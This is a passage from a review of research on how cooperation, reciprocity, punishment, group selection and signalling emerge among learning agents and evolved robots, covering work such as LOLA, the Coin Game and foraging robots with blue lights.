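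Geng and colleagues ran simulations in which the agents' initial estimates favoured refusing in every situation. Averaged over 100 runs, the agents still gave up constant refusal and adopted win-stay, lose-shift. The researchers attribute this change to sampling noise. Agents update their estimates from a limited batch of experience, and an unusual batch can make helping look better than it is for long enough that both agents start to help. This noise falls with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch halves it. When the researchers varied the batch size in a stag hunt, agents with smaller batches moved to cooperation faster.

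The conditions in these runs favoured cooperation. With b = 5 and c = 1, win-stay, lose-shift needs a γ of only about one quarter, and the runs used 0.999. Exploration started at 100% and fell to 1%, so at first both agents acted at random and helped together about a quarter of the time. The runs show that learners can escape mutual refusal under good conditions, but they provide little evidence about what happens near the thresholds.

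Tit-for-tat may still matter as a temporary stage. In a further simulation, agents learned which of 100 fixed strategies to use, each defined by the probability of helping after the partner had helped and the probability of helping after the partner had refused. The agents began with no preference and moved first towards always defecting, then to tit-for-tat, which made the later stages possible. They then moved to a generous version of tit-for-tat that still helps about a quarter of the time after a refusal. From there they cycled between generous tit-for-tat, always cooperating and the reverse of tit-for-tat, while cooperation stayed close to 100%.

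Learners can also cooperate when refusing would earn them more. Geng and colleagues found that two identical learners with optimistic initial estimates can end up helping most of the time in a donation game with no repetition, if the exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b), or about 0.42 when b = 3 and c = 1. An agent rarely tries the action it doesn't favour, so its estimate for that action is out of date. When both agents switch to refusing, their rewards drop at once and so does their estimate for refusing, while their old, high estimate for helping remains. So they switch back. Something similar might explain the unexpected cooperation in Rosseau and colleagues' experiment. The effect disappears when agents explore enough, because refusing was always the better action. Anyone who claims to have found reciprocity among learners should therefore check that the agents would lose by refusing.

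### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

An ordinary learner that refuses to cooperate and goes unpunished this round doesn't consider that its partner will learn from the experience. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that takes this learning into account. A LOLA agent still seeks only its own reward, but it predicts how its partner's policy would change after one ordinary learning step and adjusts its own policy to do well against the updated one. It can also account for how its current behaviour will affect the direction of that step.

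The repeated prisoner's dilemma used to test LOLA agents becomes a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 if we add 2 to every payoff. Agents that always help each other then get 1 per round, and agents that always refuse get 0. After 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged 0.02 and pairs of LOLA agents 0.94. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for ordinary learners. When the agents had to estimate the learning steps from samples of play, the probability for LOLA agents fell to 66.4%. When a LOLA agent was paired with an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent got 0.72 and the learner 0.46. Both got less than agents in a LOLA pair (0.96) but far more than ordinary learners paired with each other. An agent would therefore gain by switching to LOLA whichever method its partner used.

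LOLA was also tested in a grid world called the Coin Game, in which an agent gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. Ordinary learners took whatever coins they could reach. When LOLA agents had direct access to the partner's network, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. When they had to infer the partner's policy from its behaviour, the share fell to about 60%, not much better than picking up coins indiscriminately.

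LOLA is also conceptually flawed because each agent assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as arrogant because they expect to influence their partner without having to adapt to its influence on them. *LOQA* (2024) lists several attempted repairs, including COLA, which addresses this inconsistency, and a method that blends LOLA with a more stable variant.

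*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explained, some years later, why LOLA worked. The researchers trained agents that could observe a partner over many games and so see it learn. Paired with ordinary learners, these agents discovered extortion, a strategy in which the partner gains by helping more but the extorter gets the larger share. When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards helping, and they ended up cooperating.

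Learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other only in groups that also contained ordinary learners. Playing against ordinary learners showed them that a conditional threat changes a learner's behaviour, which gave them a reason to try extortion instead of always refusing to cooperate. Meeting other extorters then gave them a reason to give up extortion. Groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection because nobody visibly learned during play, so the agents had no evidence that their conduct affected anyone.

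Meulemans and colleagues argue that LOLA happens to combine both pressures. A LOLA agent models its partner as a learner that starts from the partner's real policy and is still close to it after one step. When they made LOLA look 20 steps ahead, the modelled learner drifted too far from the real partner, and both agents tried to extort each other and earned little.

The most recent version needs neither special calculations nor a separate class of learners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks that could remember an entire 100-round game. Each agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with a fixed strategy, drawn at random from all those that react only to the previous round. The agent wasn't told which kind of partner it had, so to do well it had to work out the partner's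 strategy during the game and adapt to it. This is called in-context learning because the network's connection strengths don't change while it plays.

Both training methods that Weis and colleagues tried led the learning agents to cooperate, across 10 random starting points. The agents ended up defecting when the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or when they told the agents at the outset whom they were playing. Weis and colleagues explain the effect of identifying the partner by the first step of their mechanism, in which an agent that has to adapt to its partner during a game can be extorted. When two such agents try to extort each other, they settle on cooperation. An agent that already knows its partner is another learner doesn't need to adapt, so its partner can't extort it.

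This complicates the idea that reciprocity requires recognition. Each agent kept the same partner for 100 rounds, so it never had to tell its partner apart from other agents. Knowing who the partner was made things worse, and the agents needed instead to respond to how the partner behaved.

The evidence has some weak points. For one of the two methods, removing the fixed strategies also meant replacing the networks' initial training data, so that comparison changed two things at once. The other method had no initial training, so its comparison is cleaner, but it was less reliable in a separate test of the mechanism, where two extorters first moved towards cooperation and then, from some starting points, fell back into defection. The fixed number of rounds should also have allowed cooperation to unravel from the end. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for networks this small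 to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable learner might not behave that way.

Ordinary learners, which don't anticipate each other's learning, failed to reciprocate in Foerster and colleagues' experiments but succeeded in Geng and colleagues' simulations. One likely reason is the value of help. Foerster, Meulemans, Weis and their colleagues all used prisoner's dilemmas equivalent to b = 2 and c = 1, where win-stay, lose-shift is never stable for ordinary learners, while Geng and colleagues used b = 5. Noise may matter too. One set of Foerster and colleagues' learners calculated their updates exactly and the other used batches of 4,000 games, so neither got much of the random push that Geng and colleagues rely on. Running Geng and colleagues' simulations with b = 2 would help to separate the two explanations. For now, the results from these agents, none of which exchanged messages,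 suggest that anticipating a partner's learning is a substitute for more favourable conditions and that cooperation can arise without it.

### Leaving a bad partner

An agent that can choose its partners can also respond to a refusal by leaving. Suppose everyone else in the donation game helps, and leaves any partner that refuses. If a defector can find a new partner immediately, it gets 3 every round, while helpers get 2. Leaving then makes things worse, because the defector escapes retaliation. If the defector has to spend one round looking, it gets 3 every other round, and helping is better for it when γ is above one half. This is the same condition as for win-stay, lose-shift, because in both cases a refusal is followed by one round without cooperation.

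The option to leave supports helping only if losing a partner leaves an agent worse off. Defectors can bring this about themselves. When helpers stay together and defectors keep losing their partners, most of the agents looking for a partner are defectors, so a defector will usually be paired with another defector. The agents' own choices then produce the assortment that Wang and colleagues had to arrange by matching cooperators in Cleanup. Random movement, as in De and colleagues' grid world, has no such effect. A related option, voluntary participation, lets agents decline to play. Geng and colleagues leave it to future work.

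### Who pays for punishment

In games between two agents, an agent that punishes its partner by refusing help loses little and sometimes gains. Suppose an agent plays win-stay, lose-shift with γ = 0.9, b = 3 and c = 1, and its partner has just refused to help it. The partner is about to refuse again, and cooperation will resume only after a round in which both refuse. Refusing earns the agent 2.8 more than helping, because it saves 1 and restores cooperation a round sooner. Under the leading eight, a good agent that refuses to help a bad partner saves 1 and keeps its reputation. Under image scoring, by contrast, punishing leaves the agent 1.43 worse off when γ and q are both 0.9, because it saves 1 but loses help worth 2.43.

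In a public goods game, an agent that stops contributing in response to a free-rider also harms the members who contributed. A sanction therefore has to target the free-rider, and some agent has to impose it. In the earlier example, with four agents and M = 2, each unit contributed returns 0.5 to every member, so a fine of more than 0.5 is enough to make a free-rider contribute. Suppose the punisher gives up 1 unit to impose the fine. If the free-rider then contributes for one round, the punisher gets back 0.5, a net loss of 0.5. If the effect lasts for three rounds, the punisher gets back 1.5, a net gain of 0.5, but the other two contributors gain 1.5 each without giving up anything to punish. Each of them would therefore rather leave the punishing to someone else, which theorists call the second-order free-rider problem.

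The five agents in Wang and colleagues' version of Cleanup were in this position, and they did not cooperate even though they could fine free-riders at little loss to themselves. The second-order problem may be part of the reason, but the agents also had to learn that fining someone now could lead to more apples much later.

Meulemans and colleagues had more success with CleanUp-lite, a simplified two-player game in which an agent can "zap" the other and freeze it for a while. Learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group earned more when they played each other than agents trained with earlier methods did. They also shared the cleaning more equally and zapped less, and their zapping declined during training. Freezing the only rival leaves all the apples to the agent that fired, as the beam did in Gathering, so a zap can be an attack as easily as a punishment. The decline could therefore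 mean that zapping worked as a deterrent, since a credible threat rarely has to be carried out, or that the agents had stopped attacking each other for apples. A run without zapping could have distinguished these explanations, but the researchers compared only training methods.

With two players, the question of who enforces cooperation doesn't really come up, because an agent that gets its partner to clean receives the benefit and has nobody else to leave the job to. One could apply Geng and colleagues' stability test to a larger group by checking whether an agent that contributes but never punishes does better than one that does both. They also leave punishment to future work.

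## Benefits of belonging to a group

Catnee's conjecture also required some benefit from living in a group. This could mean that agents produce more together than separately, or that agents in successful groups leave more copies of themselves than agents in unsuccessful ones. An experimenter can arrange either without the other, and they need separate treatment because each member of a very productive group can still have a reason to do nothing.

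### Productive groups and free-riders

In a public goods game with five agents, a multiplication factor M of 3 and a contribution of 1 unit, the pot grows from 5 units to 15 if everyone contributes. Each agent then gets 3 back, a net gain of 2. But each unit returns only 3/5, or 0.6, to the agent that contributed it. An agent that contributes nothing while the other four contribute gains 2.4, and an agent that contributes alone loses 0.4. Whatever the others do, an agent is 0.4 better off free-riding than contributing.

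Raising the group's productivity removes this incentive only once M exceeds 5. At M = 4.9, full cooperation would give each agent a net gain of 3.9, but a contributor still loses 0.02 on each unit. Higher productivity does make it easier for another factor, such as relatedness, to favour contributing. At M = 3, a contributor loses 0.4 on each unit and the other four gain 2.4 between them, so by Hamilton's rule relatives will contribute if r is above one sixth. At M = 2, r would have to be above 0.375.

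The incentives change if agents benefit only when enough of them contribute. Suppose five agents each get 3 units if at least three of them contribute 1 unit, and nothing otherwise. When exactly two others contribute, an agent gets 2 by joining them and 0 by staying out, so a selfish agent will contribute. When three others already contribute, or fewer than two do, joining wastes a unit. Selfish agents can therefore settle into a state where three contribute and two free-ride, or one where nobody contributes.

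*Beneficial laggards* analyses games of this kind with selection among both individuals and groups. Cooperators and free-riders can coexist stably, even when the benefit rises gradually around the threshold instead of jumping. Selection among groups doesn't necessarily favour the group with the most cooperators, because a group does best at some optimal level of investment. A free-rider that keeps the group from exceeding that level does no harm. A simulation may therefore have produced cooperation even if some agents end up contributing nothing.

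### Work that one agent cannot do alone

Agents have less reason to free-ride when they can't gain more by doing something else. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, tested simulated robots in such a situation two years before their food-sharing experiment. Teams of ten robots searched an arena for tokens and pushed them to a strip beside a wall. One robot could push a small token and earn 1 point for delivering it. A large token needed at least two robots to push it, and its delivery earned 1 point for every robot in the team, even those that hadn't helped.

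Each robot had five infrared sensors, a simple camera and a neural network with three hidden neurons. The network kept no memory from one moment to the next. Its only outputs set the speeds of the two wheels, so the robots could signal only through their movements. The researchers evolved 100 teams at a time for 300 generations and repeated each condition 20 times.

When the arena contained only four large tokens, even unrelated robots evolved to work together to push them, although selection depended on each robot's own score. They did so without communication or an assigned division of labour. Delivering a large token earned a robot 1 point that it could not have earned alone. An idle team-mate got the same point but no more, so free-riding had no advantage over pushing.

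Teams of clones did better still, with the best scores up to 70% higher. The clones still did better when the researchers controlled for two factors that could have contributed to this lead. They equalised the number of genomes tested for clones and mixed teams, and for each large token they gave 5 points to each of the two robots that pushed it instead of 1 point to all ten robots. Waibel and colleagues suggest that clones do better because each has to coordinate with only one kind of partner, whereas a robot in a mixed team has nine different partners and gets a new set every generation.

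Adding six small tokens to the arena led the unrelated robots to collect most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. A large token was harder to deliver and required a partner, but it still earned its pusher only 1 point, the same as a small one. Its other 9 points went to team-mates. Clones continued to favour the large tokens. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, write that the unrelated robots "invariably" specialised in small tokens, which is slightly too strong because they also collected a few large ones in the original experiment.

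A task that needed two robots was therefore enough for cooperation only when no solitary task competed with it. A selfish agent responds only to its own share of the reward. In the mixed arena, a large token was worth ten times as much as a small one to the team, but no more to each robot pushing it. In the stag hunt, by contrast, each hunter's share of the stag is worth more than anything it could catch alone. In a richer simulated world, where agents nearly always have something else to do, the existence of jointly profitable tasks is weak evidence that agents will take them on.

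### When free-riding damages the source of the benefit

Geng and colleagues use a larger-group version of the two-agent game, in which refusing to help degrades a shared environment, to calculate how large a group can be before the threat of degradation no longer sustains cooperation. In this version, n learning agents repeatedly play a public goods game with a multiplication factor of M_A in the prosperous state and a lower M_B in the degraded one. In the prosperous state, each defector adds 1/n to the probability that the environment degrades before the next round. A degraded environment recovers only after a round in which everyone contributes.

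If everyone else always contributes, an agent that withholds its unit once in the prosperous state saves 1 − M_A/n. With probability 1/n the environment then degrades. Because everyone contributes in the next round, it recovers straight away, but in that one round each agent gets M_A − M_B less than it otherwise would. Discounted by one step, the loss is γ(M_A − M_B), and since it happens with probability 1/n, the expected loss is γ(M_A − M_B)/n. Contributing is the better choice if this is larger than the saving. Multiplying both sides by n gives the condition:

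n < M_A + γ(M_A − M_B)

In the degraded state, an agent that withholds a unit saves 1 − M_B/n, which is always less than 1, but it is certain to delay the recovery by a round and so loses the full γ(M_A − M_B). If that loss is at least 1, agents contribute in the degraded state at any group size, and only the prosperous state limits how large the group can be.

Geng and colleagues' simulations used M_A = 2.8, M_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, which puts the limit on group size at about 4.4 agents. In a group of four, an agent that free-rides in the prosperous state saves 0.3 and can expect to lose 0.4. In a group of five, it saves 0.44 and can expect to lose 0.32. Adding a fifth member makes free-riding profitable because each contributor gets back a smaller share of its unit and each defector is less likely to ruin the environment.

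The limit on group size rises if the damage lasts longer. If a degraded environment recovers only one time in ten when everyone contributes, and the other values are unchanged, Geng and colleagues' general formula gives a limit of 18 agents. Agents could also follow a harsher policy, contributing while the environment is prosperous and stopping once it degrades. The threat of permanent ruin could in principle sustain cooperation among up to 1,800 agents. But as with grim trigger, cooperation can restart after a mistake only by accident.

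Universal defection is also stable whenever the group faces a dilemma, so meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that learners will cooperate. In the simulations, 105 agents that initially favoured defecting learned to cooperate in groups of three, but cooperation became less common as groups grew. Agents that belonged to fewer groups reached cooperation sooner. Under natural selection, sparse connections help by bringing cooperators together. Geng and colleagues instead attribute the effect on learners to sampling noise, which is greater when an agent has fewer interactions to learn from.

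### Selection among groups

In all these examples, a group benefit changes behaviour only if enough of it returns to the individual. Cooperation may also evolve through selection among groups, because groups of cooperators may grow and multiply faster than groups of defectors, even while defectors do better inside each group. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016) explain that the main obstacle is getting a group of altruists to form. Such a group might outcompete a group of free-riders, but altruism first has to spread far enough for it to exist, and free-riders inside each group hinder that spread.

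In *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, Traulsen and Nowak (2006) show how chance can overcome this obstacle. They divide a population into m groups of at most n agents. Agents play a donation game with members of their own group, reproduce according to their payoffs, and leave their offspring in the same group. A group that reaches the maximum size can split in two, and another group then disappears to make room. Groups whose members reproduce faster reach the maximum size more often, so selection between groups results from the reproduction of individuals.

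Selection among groups favours cooperators in this model if b/c > 1 + n/m. With ten groups of up to ten agents, b/c has to exceed 2. With 100 groups of the same size, it has to exceed only 1.1, but with ten groups of up to 100 agents, it has to exceed 11. Small groups help because random births and deaths can leave a small group with only cooperators, despite the defectors' advantage. Having many groups helps because it increases competition among groups relative to competition within them.

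The formula assumes that payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction and that groups rarely split. Khan (2007), in *Group & kin selection*, points out that groups in this model persist for a long time with only internal dynamics acting on them. Each group therefore has time to become all cooperators or all defectors before it splits, so the competition is mostly between uniform groups. If groups split often or exchanged many members, more of them would stay mixed, and free-riders would spread along with the cooperators they benefit from.

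*Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) concludes that altruism can spread when it is initially rare, at realistic group sizes and levels of migration, provided that it is contingent. The analysis uses a repeated public goods game, in which agents can make their help depend on what others do. This result challenges the expectation that migration undermines altruism by mixing the groups, and it suggests that group structure and reciprocity may work together.

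However, even in models with reciprocity, adding groups doesn't always make agents more cooperative. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* finds that cooperation rises with the number of groups and then levels off. But when the total population is held at 120, dividing it into groups raises cooperation if b is 1.5, lowers it if b is 3 and makes no difference if b is 6.

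*Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* (de Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier, 2013) combined a model with competition experiments on swarming, a costly form of collective movement in bacteria. Group-level selection could favour swarming because swarming let the whole population expand. But bacteria that always paid the cost had an advantage only when relatedness was high. Bacteria that regulated their swarming genes did well under a wider range of conditions, since they benefited from the expansion without always paying the full cost.

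### Is group selection really kin selection?

Traulsen and Nowak regarded group selection as a distinct process that operates in everything from the first cells to national economies. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, replied that kin selection theory yields all of Traulsen and Nowak's results. Offspring in Traulsen and Nowak's model stay in their parents' group, so group-mates tend to be relatives.

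The condition b/c > 1 + n/m can be rearranged as b × m/(m + n) > c, which is Hamilton's rule with m/(m + n) in place of r. With ten groups of up to ten agents, this fraction is one half. On this reading, small groups and a large number of groups matter because they make group-mates more similar to each other than to the rest of the population.

Many biologists now accept that kin selection and group selection are equivalent descriptions, but they still disagree. In *Are kin and group selection rivals or friends?*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the two are equivalent as statistical methods, which leaves open what causes evolutionary change. He proposes locating populations in a "K-G space", which separates the contribution of kinship from that of group structure. David Sloan Wilson, a biologist who defends group selection, agrees with about half of this analysis and disputes the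 rest in TVOL's *Master Class*, an online conversation with Birch.

The choice of description makes little difference to predicting whether cooperation spreads, as long as the calculation is correct. It matters more to an experimenter who wants to know which ingredient to remove. The token robots help here because Waibel and colleagues varied kinship and the method of selection separately. Under individual selection, a robot's own score determined its chance of being a parent. Under team selection, the team's total score determined which teams supplied parents, and each parent was a random member of its team. The table shows which tokens the robots favoured when the arena contained both kinds.

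| Team | Individual selection | Team selection |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Large tokens | Large tokens |
| Unrelated robots | Small tokens | Large tokens |

The method of selection did not significantly affect the performance of clones in any of the three arenas. All ten clones in a team carry the same genome, so that genome has the same chance of being copied whether the procedure adds up their individual chances or uses the team's total. Team selection was enough to make unrelated robots favour large tokens, even though team-mates were no more similar than robots picked at random.

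Pushing large tokens under team selection was cooperation that also benefited the robot doing it, even though it looks like altruism without relatedness. The team's score was also each robot's fitness, so a robot that collected small tokens while its team-mates pushed large ones was no more likely to be copied than they were. In the five-agent public goods game from earlier, contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.4 but raises the group's total by 2. If each member's reproduction depends on an equal share of that total, the contributor gains 0.4 instead of losing 0.4. Traulsen and Nowak's agents didn't have this protection, because defectors reproduced faster than cooperators in the same group.

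Team selection was also an inefficient way to improve unrelated robots, because a genome could be much better or worse than the rest of its team. In the arena with only small tokens, where robots had no need to cooperate, unrelated teams under team selection did worse than every other combination. In the mixed arena, they collected more large tokens than unrelated teams under individual selection, but their total scores didn't differ significantly.

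### Evolving what learners find rewarding

Wang and colleagues applied a similar idea in 2018 to agents that learn during their lives. They wanted to find out whether evolution could supply the motives that make self-interested learners cooperate in Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and in some conditions also a reward network, which could add to or subtract from the reward the agent got from apples. The reward network had only two hidden units. Its input was a running record of each player's recent rewards, in which a reward lost half its weight after about 27 steps.

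Agents learned faster than their reward networks evolved. While playing, an agent adjusted its policy to collect more of the combined reward from apples and from its reward network. Evolution copied and mutated the reward networks according to fitness, which was the apples collected minus the penalties for tagging and didn't include the reward from the network. An agent could therefore learn to find its neighbours' success rewarding, but evolution would select against its reward network if this made the agent collect fewer apples.

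Five agents from a population of 50 played each game, and 500 games ran in parallel. Under random matching, any five agents could meet. Under assortative matching, the experimenters ranked the agents by recent cooperativeness and grouped those with similar ranks. They measured cooperativeness in Cleanup by the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning, and in Harvest by how far an agent's return had fallen below the average.

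The researchers also tried having all five players in a game share a single reward network, while each player used a different policy network. The procedure copied policy networks according to the individual player's return and reward networks according to the group's total return. It always matched these players at random.

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | 400 |
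| None | Assortative | Same as baseline | Same as baseline |
| One per agent | Random | No better than baseline | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by all five | Random | Very high | Very high |

The second row shows that assortment had no effect by itself here, although it is enough for unconditional help to spread in the simple models of selection. A learner that cleaned might get better partners in later games, but it learned from rewards within a game of 1,000 steps, and cleaning earned none. Assortment worked only with a reward network that could turn the success of others into an immediate reward. Under random matching, these networks tended to evolve to be selfish, so they needed assortment too.

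Assortative matching also needed a reliable measure of cooperativeness, which the experimenters calculated from the game but agents don't usually have. The shared network solved both games without such a measure, and performed about as well as an earlier method that used a hand-designed aversion to inequality.

Group selection inspired Wang and colleagues' shared reward network, but the design can equally be described in terms of kinship, because the five players in each game were clones with respect to that network. Scoring a network by its players' average individual return would have given exactly one fifth of the group's total, so the ranking would have been the same. Individual and team selection coincided for the cloned robots for the same reason. The experiment therefore doesn't show that selection on group return would work among agents with different reward networks. Testing that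 would require giving each agent its own network and selecting those networks by the group's total, as in the robot experiment with unrelated teams, and none of the conditions did this.

The researchers note that their method isn't a typical case of group selection, because policy networks constantly switched to new reward networks instead of staying in one group. They compare the shared reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread independently of the success of any individual who follows it. This interpretation may be more natural, but it assumes that everyone in a group follows the same norm, which is much of what a theory of norms would have to explain.

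In the shared network that evolved in Cleanup, one of the two final connection weights was close to zero, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a simple preference for other agents being rewarded. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs. The researchers suggest that agents there needed a more complicated motive that also discouraged others from picking too many apples. Returns became very equal in Harvest but stayed less equal in Cleanup, even when the group did well. Harvest players also tagged each other less with the shared network than with individual ones, so fines don't seem to explain the shared network's success.

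A second version of the reward network used each player's expected future rewards instead of its recent ones. It generally did worse and was less stable, probably because the expectations were unreliable until the agents learned to predict their rewards. Both versions assumed that every agent had exact information about how well the others were doing. The researchers suggested replacing this information with something like a visible smile or frown, and adding noise or even deception.

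### Giving every agent the team's reward

A designer who only wants a team to cooperate can give every agent the group's total reward instead of evolving motives. In the five-agent public goods game with M = 3, each contribution raises that total by 2, so every agent does better by contributing. The same is true for any M above 1. This is an even stronger version of writing concern for others into the reward, since each agent values the others' payoffs as much as its own. Because a shared reward removes the conflict of interest, cooperation under it doesn't show that individually rewarded agents could cooperate.

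Even without a conflict of interest, an agent has to work out what its own actions contributed, which is called the credit assignment problem. If each contribution adds 2 to the total and four other agents each contribute at random half of the time, their choices make the total vary by a standard deviation of 2, which is as large as the effect of the agent's own contribution. With 100 other agents, the standard deviation is 10, and the agent would need about 25 times as many rounds to detect its own effect equally well. An idle agent also receives a reward when the others work, so it may learn to stay idle.

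The robots had a version of this problem when each large token gave 1 point to everyone. In the arena with only large tokens, unrelated teams performed about equally well under individual and team selection, because every member of a team got the same score either way. When Waibel and colleagues gave points only to the robots that pushed the token and tested genomes equally, individual selection produced better teams than team selection. A similar change in the mixed arena gave the same ranking.

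Rewarding the pushers directly also changes the dilemma. If each pusher gets 5 points, a large token is worth more to a robot than a small one, provided that a partner arrives, so the mixed arena becomes much more like a stag hunt. However, someone must identify the contributors and reward them, which is easy when two robots push a token and much harder when the benefit comes from clean water or from apples that nobody picked.

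## Communication: condition or consequence

Communication could support cooperation by letting agents tell the rest of the group when they see another cleaning the water, so that everyone knows who has contributed. Catnee's conjecture lists communication as a requirement, and Williams (2006), in *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation*, assumes that it is "essential for cooperation". But the agents in his simulations, whose tribes compete to stack bricks, use signals that he designed. Agents that start without signals have to develop them, and they may do so only if they already have some reason to help each other.

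### How signalling starts

A signal has no effect until another agent responds to it, and an agent gains nothing by responding until signals carry information. *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* (Quinn, 2001) describes two ways around this apparent paradox. In the first, animals benefit from noticing what others do, such as the movements that come just before an attack. Once they react to such a movement, the animal making it may evolve to exploit the reaction, and the movement becomes a signal. In the second, the response exists before the signal. For example, males of one species of water mite court females by vibrating the water, perhaps because females already used vibrations to find prey.

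*Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* (Blythe and Scott-Phillips, 2014) tested whether communication can also start from nothing. The agents lived on a grid with food at random locations, and each had a light. Four heritable numbers set how often an agent moved, whether it moved towards or away from lights, how often it used its own light, and whether it did so on or away from food. When all four numbers started at zero, communication did not evolve in any of 500 runs of 1,000 generations, although the agents would have benefited from it.

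Communication could evolve if the agents began with half of the system, either lighting up on food or moving towards lights. It evolved more readily when they began by lighting up on food. The researchers attributed the difference to whether the missing half was useful by itself. An agent that starts to move about finds more food even if no other agent signals, whereas an agent that starts to use its light gains nothing until another agent responds. When the researchers adjusted the agents' scores to cancel the advantage of moving, the difference disappeared.

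Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, calculate how accurate early communication must be to benefit a team that shares one reward. A speaker knows which of several options is correct, and a listener has to guess. The team gets 1 unit for a correct guess, plus a fixed bonus if the speaker does some useful work instead of signalling. With five options and a bonus of 0.5, a team that never communicates averages 0.7 (0.5 from the work and 0.2 from guessing), while a team that communicates perfectly gets 1. Giving up the work to signal therefore helps the team only if the listener then guesses correctly more than 70% of the time. Slightly better guessing isn't enough, so a population can get stuck without communication even when everyone would do better with it.

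An outside source of signals may help. If food sometimes gives off a signal, agents learn to approach it, and an agent that has found food can then attract its partner by producing the same signal. Cope and McBurney tested this with pairs of agents that had to reach food together. In their evolutionary runs, 3 of 10 populations succeeded whether or not agents could copy the food's signal. All the reinforcement learners succeeded. They averaged 11.9 when they could copy one of the food's five signals, 9.8 when they could copy none, and 8.5 when their signals were exactly the same as the food's, probably because listeners then couldn't tell a partner from food. Cope and McBurney never switched off the agents' signals, so it isn't clear how well the pairs would have done without them.

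Quinn's robots had no special channel for signals. Two of them started within range of each other's proximity sensors, about 5 cm, and had ten seconds to travel 25 cm together without colliding or losing contact. One had to lead and the other follow, but neither had an assigned role, and the sensors didn't reveal which way the other robot was facing. Populations solved the task in 27 of 30 runs.

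In the run that Quinn analysed in detail, both robots turned until they faced each other. The first to finish turning moved close to its partner and rocked back and forth. When the partner sensed how close it was, it reversed and the first robot followed. This exchange grew out of behaviour that had evolved for other reasons. Robots had evolved to stop or turn to avoid collisions, which left some pairs stuck face to face, and some robots then evolved to back away from the deadlock.

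None of the agents in these three experiments had a reason to deceive. Quinn scored each pair jointly, Cope and McBurney did the same for each team, and Blythe and Scott-Phillips made each light visible only to agents with identical settings.

### Signals that cost the sender something

Honest signalling is harder to explain when it leaves the sender worse off. Suppose an agent finds ten units of food and could eat them all. If it calls a neighbour, the caller loses every unit the neighbour eats, so the cost c equals the benefit b. By Hamilton's rule, calling then can't spread unless r exceeds 1, which is impossible here. But if the agent can eat only six units, the neighbour can eat the other four without the caller losing anything. Telling others about food is therefore a prosocial act in its own right, and an altruistic one if the caller loses by it overall.

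Reggia, Schulz and colleagues (2001) varied these costs and benefits in *Conditions Enabling the Evolution of Inter-Agent Signaling in an Artificial World*. Their agents looked for food and fled from predators, and could evolve to signal about either. A food signal attracted competitors, and any signal could attract a predator. Food signals were most likely to evolve when food was hard to find but each site held a lot of it, which fits the arithmetic above. Alarm signals were common whenever predators were a serious threat and a warning could help agents escape. Both kinds of signalling evolved more easily when parents were neighbours and their offspring stayed nearby, as one would expect if the signals often reached relatives.

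The design also made signalling easier to evolve. One gene controlled both sending and receiving food signals, and another did the same for alarms. A single mutation could therefore produce both a signal and the response to it, and no agent could receive either kind of signal without also sending it.

### Robots with blue lights

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved signals in a setting where such cheating was possible. Colonies of ten simulated robots searched a square arena three metres wide containing a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range, by the shade of the floor beneath it. For every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each colony had ten one-minute trials.

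Every robot could also emit blue light that the others could see. The light used no energy and had no built-in meaning. But only eight robots could fit around the food at once, so a robot that attracted others risked being pushed away. A neural network with ten inputs, three outputs and no hidden neurons controlled each robot, and its 30 connection strengths started at random values.

The researchers compared colonies of clones (r = 1) with colonies of unrelated robots (r = 0). For each kind of colony, they tested selection of the best 20% of individual robots and selection of all the robots from the best 20% of colonies. For each of the four combinations, 20 separate populations of 100 colonies evolved for 500 generations. The researchers then repeated the whole experiment with the blue lights disabled from the start.

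| Colony | Selection | Performance compared with disabled lights | Main use of blue light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony | Higher | Marking food or poison |
| Clones | Individual | Higher | Marking food or poison |
| Unrelated robots | Colony | Higher | Marking food or poison |
| Unrelated robots | Individual | Lower | Luring others away from food |

Robots with disabled lights still became much better at foraging in all four combinations, and more than half of them found the food within 30 seconds. Clones under colony selection did best, while unrelated robots under colony selection did worst. Robots that could signal foraged better than those with disabled lights wherever they shared their genes or were under colony selection.

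Under colony selection, the clones evolved two codes. In 12 of the 20 populations, robots lit up blue near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they tended to light up near the poison, and in seven of these they avoided blue light. The food code performed better, averaging 259.6 compared with 197.0 for the poison code. A robot could keep signalling while it fed, and its blue light remained visible when feeding robots blocked the red light of the food.

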